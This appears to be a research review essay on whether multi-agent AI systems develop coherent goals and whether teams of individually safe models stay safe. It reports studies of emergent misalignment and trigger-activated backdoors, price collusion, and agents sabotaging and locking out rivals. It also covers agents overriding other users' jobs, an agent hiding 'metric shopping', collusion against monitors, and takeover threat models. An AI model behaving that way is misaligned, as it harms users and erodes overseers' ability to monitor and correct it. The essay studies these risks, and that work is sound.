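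The best models fall similarly short of doing whole jobs on other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives agents tasks from banking, law and consulting that take a professional several hours, and the best agent scores 75.5%. If an agent had that chance of success on each of ten linked tasks, it would get all ten right about 6% of the time. Mercor, which designed the test, sells services to AI developers. The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to testing a job, because agents have to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules for a simulated nine-hour day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. We would expect gaps this wide if small differences in reliability multiply over a long chain of tasks.

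None of these trials gave the same work to a set of separate tools with human checks between them, so they don't show which arrangement is better today. They do show that without any checks, a firm would release a lot of unacceptable work. Adoption figures are little help in comparing the two arrangements. Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart, but that includes both people who ask a chatbot one question a day and people who hand over a whole workflow.

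Epoch AI dropped making basic charts from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step, and Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models reach the full standard on each. Epoch AI would then be automating its work one task at a time, with people still choosing what to chart and deciding whether the result is right. An AI reviewer could take over some of that checking, but in the November trial the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

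## Does integration produce coherent goals?

Dai's enormous firm would work only if every copy of the AI had the same aims in every department and kept them from year to year. An AI with such aims, called coherent goals, would pursue them whether it was negotiating with a supplier, writing a commentary or choosing whom to hire, without being reminded. Drexler's services don't need coherent goals, because each delivers one bounded result and stops. But some researchers expect any sufficiently capable agent to develop coherent goals, whether or not its developers intended it.

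### The money pump

The case for this expectation starts with the claim that someone with circular preferences can be exploited. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, so he has his original slice and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the other person can repeat the trades to take more money. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, an academic with circular preferences over three contracts loses $60 to a dean in this way and ends up with the first contract again.

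Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual consistency requirement is to maximise *expected utility*. This means giving each outcome a number, weighting it by its probability, and picking the option with the highest total.

Yudkowsky's other main example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. To do that, he has to spend as if a life had a single price, even if he never thinks of one. Suppose surgery spends $1 million on an operation that saves one life, while nursing turns down training that would save a life for every $200,000. Moving the $1 million to nursing would lose one life and save five. Each department may be consistent by itself, but money is wasted because nobody compares them. Avoiding this waste requires shared control of the money, but not a single agent. One agent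 in charge of both budgets could notice the waste, but so could two departments that had to bid for money from a common fund.

The last step applies this to AI. If people can see that a machine much cleverer than they are is wasting resources, the machine can probably see it too and stop. Its behaviour should therefore look as if it consistently maximises something. The worry is that such a machine would also try to gain resources and protect its goals from change, because both help with almost any goal.

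### Consistency without a goal

Shah's reply, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is that every possible machine maximises something. Take any machine, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the machine would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever the machine does at each step. Even a robot that only twitches counts as a maximiser in this sense, and nobody can exploit it because it has no preferences to exploit. So predicting that a capable AI will look like an expected utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour. To conclude that the AI would be dangerous, we also have to assume that it cares about the state of the world rather than, say, its own movements.

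That assumption is often reasonable, but its support comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a program that goes round in circles earns less reward, so training discourages that behavior. Shah never denied that people might build goal-directed systems, and he became more inclined to expect them as this kind of training began to look like a plausible route to AGI. He still didn't think it was clear that the training would produce them.

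Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that systems still face pressure to become more coherent, because a system that already has some goals has a reason to get rid of habits that interfere with them. However, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* acknowledges that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

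In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step. The theorem people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that someone's choices can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if their preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve exploitation. One condition, *completeness*, is that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

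People often fail to meet this condition. Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make her prefer it, as it would if she were exactly indifferent. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. The gap seems to expose her to a money pump. She might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

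She can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This leaves her no worse off by her own standards, since she didn't prefer the egg to the album. So an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without maximising expected utility.

However, the rule depends on memory. A model that handles the first swap in one conversation and the second in another has no record of what it turned down unless a scaffold passes one on. Without that record, its best protection is a fixed ranking that gives the same answer every time. A system with good shared memory can therefore safely leave some of its preferences unsettled, while one without it has more to gain from settling them in advance. If integration automatically produced coherent goals, we would expect nearly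 the opposite.

### How consistent are models' choices?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers to get the probability of each choice.

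They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y*, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

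This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences like the one in the pizza example. For the largest models, these appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

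Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed. As models grew, their rankings became more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models' training data overlap. If so, a firm that buys AI tools from five vendors may find that they all have similar preferences.

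The format makes it hard to detect Thornley's preferential gaps, because a model with no preference still has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model can choose decisively without having a settled preference. A better test would improve one option slightly, like adding the dollar to the egg, and check whether the choices change. The main limitation is that nearly all the answers concern hypothetical outcomes, and a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones at the top.

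### Training that spreads to other subjects

Experiments that change a model's training show more directly how far its dispositions extend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before (Nature Asia, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, 2026). When asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

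*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which first reported the effect, also describes training on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was still insecure, but there was an innocent reason to write it, and the misbehaviour didn't spread. Without such a reason, something like a willingness to harm the user seems to have spread, more than a habit of writing bad code.

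Other narrow training has similar results. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced emergent misalignment in three model families. The change to the weights can be tiny. One experiment used a *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a table of weights only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

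*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for an explanation inside the models. Narrow training shifted the models' internal activity in partly the same directions on the training prompts and the test questions. The models misbehaved more on some questions than on others, and their internal activity on a question before training helped predict how they would answer it afterwards.

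This is another example of transfer, but of character rather than skill. If a company used one set of weights for both programming and medical advice, a bad round of programming training might lead the medical adviser to give harmful advice. Separately trained models would avoid this problem. With shared weights, good conduct could in principle also spread from one role to all the others.

But shared weights don't guarantee a single character. In another of the 2025 experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It also became misaligned on other subjects, but only when the trigger was present. The same weights behaved like two different assistants, and anyone who didn't know the trigger would have missed the second.

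Attempts to spread good conduct have had mixed success. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training carried over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. It also helped to train them on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

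Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraging. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalize much better than others. But Dai's firm needs copies with the same aims in every department, and developers can't yet reliably give even one model the same aims across contexts.

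### Inconsistent failures in long tasks

A model that answers single questions consistently might still lose its way over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time, as we would expect if they were pursuing the wrong goal. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

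error = bias² + variance

Suppose a company's profit is $100,000. One model always reports $90,000, and another reports $90,000 half the time and $110,000 the other half. Their average squared errors are equal, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first model scores 0 and the second 1.

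The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their failures became. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer. But even on the same task, long attempts were much less consistent than short ones, though about as successful.

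Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, they failed more consistently than smaller models on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

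Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, doesn't fully support this because it is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a new one has 0.04 and 0.06. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, even though the new model has less variance and less total error. Inconsistent mistakes also don't imply inconsistent aims, since a chess player who always wants to win can blunder differently in every game.

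The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The experiments don't cover that case, which is the one people worry about most.

Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts makes failures more consistent. Averaging the answers of *E* copies divides the variance by *E* but leaves the bias unchanged. If one copy has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.15, its error-incoherence is 60%. Averaging the answers of ten copies lowers it to 13%. A group of copies that votes can therefore be more coherent than any one of them, including in the mistakes they share. Hägele and colleagues warn that this is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. The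 copies would have to vote before they acted.

### Can a group have goals of its own?

Voting works well for a single question, but on several connected questions it can produce contradictory answers even if every member is consistent. Suppose three agents review a quarterly report and agree that it should go out only if the figures are right (P) and the commentary is sound (Q).

| | P: figures right | Q: commentary sound | P and Q: send the report |
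|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

As a group, the agents have decided that the figures are right and the commentary is sound, but that the report doesn't meet both conditions. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If each agent tossed a coin to judge each condition, this contradiction would arise about 9% of the time with three agents, and the rate would approach 25% as the group grew.

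The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group verdicts while meeting three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, treat all members equally, and decide every question in the same way, based only on the members' opinions on that question.

A group therefore has to give something up. If the three agents vote only on P and Q and derive the decision from the results, the report goes out although two of the three would have held it back. If they vote only on whether to send it, they hold it back without an agreed reason. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right, but only if it is organised to keep its judgements consistent. Such a group will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

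A scaffold can easily supply this organisation, for instance by recording each verdict and rejecting any later one that contradicts it. Copies of one model may also need such organisation less often, because copies with the same information will usually give the same verdicts, and the dilemma can't arise in a unanimous group. The dilemma is more likely when copies see different facts, as in the groups of four that Anthropic tested.

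*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses List and Pettit's theory to describe one way human-level AIs might together become superintelligent. It suggests that many such AIs could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. People might design these groups, or the groups might emerge from a market in AI tools and services.

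This theory applies more easily to the automated corporation than to the market around it, so the market route needs further support. Prices can coordinate millions of buyers and sellers, but a market has no procedure for checking that what it does today fits with what it did yesterday. A company can use budgets, plans and managers for this. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIs could communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would make a very large group much easier to organise.

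The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem kept the same goal throughout because it was at the top of their shared tree. But a person put it there, so the example shows that a group of agents can keep a goal it is given, without showing that it will form one itself.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Decomposing Agency* (2024) helps explain how this is possible by separating agency into goals, awareness of the situation, and the abilities to plan and to carry out plans. People have all four together, but an AI system could get them from different parts. In the company that was replacing its accounting software, managers could set the goal, one model could monitor the accounts, another could plan the next steps and a third could carry them out. The system would pursue the goal even if none of the models cared about it, and the managers could redirect it by editing a page of instructions.

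### Sharing a disposition and acting on it together

Shared weights and shared memory therefore have different effects. Shared weights spread dispositions across conversations. If a model slightly favours one brand of accounting software, it may do so in each of a million conversations, and that brand's sales could rise noticeably even though nobody planned this and no conversation depends on any other.

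A plan is different because its parts have to fit together. Suppose a model has a bad tendency that appears in 1% of its conversations, and a scheme needs it to appear in five particular conversations. If the conversations are independent, that will happen about once in 10 billion tries. If they share a file, the tendency may only need to appear in one of them, where the model could write instructions for the other four. In those four, the model would only have to follow instructions, which models do far more readily than they show the tendency unprompted. An overseer that assigned the work could have the same effect without a shared file.

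The separation isn't complete, because copies can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Many of Anthropic's agents chose the same name for their code branch, and copies could likewise choose the same obvious meeting place or time. They would struggle to agree on anything that depended on facts only one of them had seen. Developers can also copy an AI's memory along with its code, as Genewein and colleagues note. The copies would then start with the same plan and lose track of one another's progress only as their experiences diverged.

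AI systems can also be under common control without sharing weights. An orchestrator with a stable aim could direct tools from five vendors towards that aim, whatever leanings the tools had. If each request looked harmless by itself, well-behaved tools might together carry out a plan that each would have refused if given the whole plan.

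## Is a group of safe models itself safe?

A group of well-behaved models can also cause harm that nobody planned. If each agent does a part that looks reasonable and none judges the whole, developers can test every agent, find nothing wrong and still release an unsafe group. Most safety research has studied single agents, so it matters a great deal whether its results carry over to groups.

### The same model, alone and in a team

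*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the team was a consulting firm in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. Each client's request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or a person. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and its data showed that the most profitable borrowers were often poor households and members of minorities who refinanced or paid late fees. In the corresponding real case, Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims that it had discriminated against minority borrowers.

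The single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing its proposal. The roles themselves are therefore less likely to explain any difference.

Seven language models from different developers then graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business quality and for ethics. Advice scored higher on business quality if it was specific, original and profitable and addressed the client's problem. The ethics score used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

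Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, refused to help the bank target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. Its response scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents advised the bank to look for customers in low-income postcodes, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend this to regulators. The team's proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

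Across the ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics when it worked alone than when it worked in a team. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets nearly full marks for ethics. But when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22% of it.

Human raters found a similar gap. Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company followed them, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents averaged 0.72 and the teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders on the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited as an ethics expert, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap is just a quirk of the AI graders.

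The other two tasks were software projects, and the researchers scored what each finished program did. One program recommended news articles, and had to attract as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation, which drew more views on average. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the teams' programs attracted more views and kept costs lower than the single agents' programs, but they also recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis.

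### How a team loses sight of a constraint

When a manager divides up a job, each helper gets a description of its own part and tends not to apply any constraint that the description omits. In the consulting firm, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections did their work without considering them. A single agent, which saw the whole request, always discussed the ethics.

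In one run of the news task, the single agent lowered an article's ranking by up to 70% if it looked like misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote documentation stating that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles by

score = 0.7*m* + 0.3*c*

where *m* is the article's misinformation score and *c* is the program's confidence in its assessment. If *c* is 0.8, an article with an *m* of 0.9 scores 0.87 and one with an *m* of 0.1 scores 0.31, so the program recommends the false article first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The team's articles also got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million.

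This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to put profit before accuracy. The formula would make sense for choosing which articles human moderators should check first, and the agent that wrote it may have thought that was its job. Readers would see the same false articles either way, but a clearer assignment could prevent a misunderstanding, while it wouldn't stop an agent willing to mislead them.

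Sometimes an agent noticed a problem, but the team carried on. Consultants busy with their own parts ignored emails about ethics, then left the senders out of later emails. Other agents accepted an unethical suggestion and added a warning or a compliance plan, whereas a single agent would have proposed an alternative. Shen and colleagues think that training models to be helpful contributes to this, because agents accommodate one another's requests as they would a user's.

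Reviews inside the software team didn't eliminate the gap. Programmers needed another agent's approval for their work, but the reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it. In one case, an agent asked a reviewer to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can even make agents less careful, since each can assume safety is another agent's responsibility. They don't measure this effect separately.

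### Which teams do worse

The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents by these amounts:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
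| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams equally, by 0.213. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored slightly better than a single Opus 4.1 agent, so a better model can make a team safer without closing the gap between teams and single agents. In consulting, the average gap was small, but Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, in tasks about a car factory and about influencing voters.

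Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, so its score had less room to fall in a team. With GPT-5 mini, single agents were more effective than teams, whose members often failed to send emails or format them correctly. OpenAI didn't train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. They found a difference between teams and single agents on only some tasks.

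Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and lines of communication of 90 AI consulting teams, and found that these made little difference to how ethically the teams behaved. The choice of model and the instructions mattered more. Teams became less ethical as more of their members were told to ignore ethics.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a more cautious summary by the same researchers, stresses that some teams are no less ethical than a single agent. The researchers tested only two kinds of team and accept that others might be safer than one agent. They also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results don't show how often teams would cause harm in ordinary work. The five models they tested are also much older than current ones. Even so, the results for Opus 4.1 include several counterexamples, and one is enough to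 refute the assumption that safe members guarantee a safe team.

People can also misuse several safe models together to cause harm that no single model would assist with, as Shen and colleagues note.

### Collusion without a conversation

Agents can also cause harm together when they are supposed to be competing. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a simulated market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and Anthropic told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel to communicate, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

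Each seller can work out alone that a price war would be costly, so they don't need to talk to each other. Suppose three sellers share 900 customers equally and make $5 on each sale, or $1,500 each per round. A seller that cuts its price by a cent could win every customer and make almost $4,500 in one round. If the others then cut their prices to cost, nobody will make a profit afterwards. In a market that lasts more than three rounds, a seller makes more by matching the others' price than by undercutting it.

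Sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, close to cost, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Anthropic describes the silent price-matching as collusion but doesn't report how far above cost the prices stayed. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) also reports agents acting as if colluding without any explicit agreement, which makes Anthropic's interpretation more plausible.

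Similar agents can also do damage that benefits none of them. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do well if they all cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the others. Although the agents could talk, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents that shared a system with limited capacity wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

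One agent that behaved this way might only be a nuisance, but testing one agent for safety wouldn't show what happens when they all do it. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and developers. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Trusting the wrong agent

A safe agent in a team can do harm by believing another agent. Anthropic tested this by having a listener make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

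Making every agent more suspicious of claims that only one member makes would help a group resist a liar, but the group would also ignore the one consultant who points out that a loan is predatory. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups often failed because they gave too little weight to a fact that only one member knew.

Training agents to protect themselves can also have side effects. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it behaved badly in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Claude lied, threatened its rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and training aimed specifically at business. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

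### When agents have conflicting instructions

Agents may also work for people who want incompatible things. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program, but told each to use a different programming language and didn't mention the other copies. It ran this 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Having the same weights didn't give the agents a common goal, because each took its goal from its instructions.

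Some of the agents eventually made peace. They realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

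In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result. This was much better than sabotage, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions because of an agreement among themselves. A group of agents can therefore stop fighting and still escape human control to some extent.

Agents can also override one another without a feud. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment where researchers shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A firm that measured only the total value of the work would therefore tend to prefer agents that interfere, even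 if its staff objected. A test of one agent serving one user would miss the problem because there would be no other users' jobs to interfere with.

### Can agents check one another?

Dividing work between agents also has safety advantages. Agents in a team can inspect each other's work, as they did when catching false claims in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers can also put a check wherever work passes between agents. In the later 1,000-agent run that Martin describes, each agent worked in a closed environment with no internet access, and its requests to the shared database and code repository passed through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

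Developers can check a single agent's commands in the same way. But a team of agents also leaves a record of how it divided the problem and what each agent reported, and much of that information would stay inside the model if one agent did all the work.

A second checker adds less if it misses the same harmful proposals as the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are independent, 1% will get past both. If they are copies of one model that succeed or fail together in 40% of cases and independently in the rest, 4.6% will get past both.

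Copies can still be useful checkers when the problem comes from what an agent has seen rather than how it was trained. Opus 4.1 could recognise predatory lending when it worked alone, so a fresh copy that read the client's request alongside the finished proposal might have caught much of what the team missed. Shen and colleagues suggest monitors as a remedy to study in future work.

If the fault comes from training, a copy will probably have it too. It may also be vulnerable to the same triggers, so one misleading file in a shared repository could affect both the agent that writes the code and the agent that checks it. For this reason, Anderson argues that monitors should ideally come from a different family of models. Shen and colleagues similarly used graders from several developers, since models tend to favour their own output. But Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more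 alike across developers as models got larger, so even these checks may not be fully independent.

Training models to work as a team can also weaken checks, because a model that has learned to go along with its teammates is unlikely to check them strictly. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrator. There is no public evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with fewer refusals for these tests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in normal use.

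### Reading what agents write

When one agent sends another a paragraph about a loan scheme, a person or a separate model can read it, whereas if a single model combines the same facts internally, researchers have to interpret patterns of numbers, which they can do only partly. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for detecting collusion in which a language model judges the agents' messages. The method also measures how much the colluding agents gain, which matters because agents that match prices through a public list have no private messages to read.

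Readable messages can also hide the sender's reasons. In one of Anthropic's contests between programming languages, an agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Anthropic could see this because it had access to the agent's reasoning. A company dealing with another firm's agent would usually see only the messages.

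Messages may also become harder to read as developers train agents to work together. Anderson points out that limits on tokens and turns encourage brief messages, which people may not understand even if the agents do. Penalising agents whenever a monitor flags their behaviour could make this worse, because they might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. If agents exchanged vectors instead of text, as Drexler suggested for his services, they would leave no plain-language record.

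Agents that train together can develop a private shorthand more easily because they can adapt to one another. Models from different vendors usually haven't trained together, so they have to write messages that an unfamiliar model can follow, and people can generally follow those messages too.

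## Which large-scale dangers need a unified agent, and which do not?

Readable messages help people catch AI agents that are plotting together, but AI could do great harm in many ways without such a plot. A criminal can supply the plan, fast programs can trigger one another by accident, and people can hand over so much work to AI that they lose their influence. These dangers depend on different kinds of integration, so dividing a system into loosely connected parts may prevent one and worsen another.

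### Deliberate takeover

The best-known worry is that AI systems will take power from people on purpose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In the later steps, some misaligned systems seek power over people, their power-seeking grows until humanity has no power left, and this permanently ruins humanity's future. Carlsmith first put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

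Carlsmith has since written that this work was too vague about why an AI would do this. In a later essay, he lists the conditions an AI would have to meet. It has to make plans and carry them through to the end. It has to understand the world well enough to see ways to gain power. It also has to care about some result in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes left to finish a coding task may not have time to steal extra computing power and use it.

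Finally, seizing power has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, its ordinary work at 60 and getting caught at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Developers can therefore make an attempt less attractive by improving security or by making ordinary work more rewarding, even if they can't give the AI perfect values.

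These conditions mostly concern goals, memory and control. They don't require a single set of weights, and Carlsmith applies them equally to an agent built from separate AI modules. A planner and an executor that had a stable aim and kept good notes could meet all of them. A service that translates one document and stops would not, however intelligent it was.

A takeover also doesn't have to involve only one AI. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that seize power together from AIs that do so separately. For example, one company's model might escape its developers' control, and a second company's model might also escape when people ask it for help, without any contact between the two. Carlsmith thinks the world could avoid depending on the good behaviour of a single dominant AI, but mainly by using other powerful AIs to restrain it, which would leave people depending on those AIs.

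### Would the AIs collude?

Using AIs to restrain one another fails if the monitor colludes with the system it monitors. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can readily prevent this. Collusion is harder when the systems are many and different, when each makes a single decision instead of dealing with the others repeatedly, when they know little about each other's situations, and when any one of them can ruin the scheme by refusing. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler added limits on which systems can communicate with each other.

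Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to build systems this way. To get a reliable answer to a hard question, they can ask several different models for proposals and several others to look for faults. Each model needs only the information relevant to its task and no memory of earlier cases.

Suppose ten reviewers see a harmful plan, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 2.8%. Copies of one model would all stay silent far more often, just as they tend to miss the same errors.

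The main weakness in applying Drexler's argument to today's teams is that they usually consist of copies of one model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that copies of one AI, or an AI and its improved successors, may naturally collude because they are likely to share goals. Carlsmith agrees that copies will tend to be aligned or misaligned together, but points out that they might still be rivals, since each copy could want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would.

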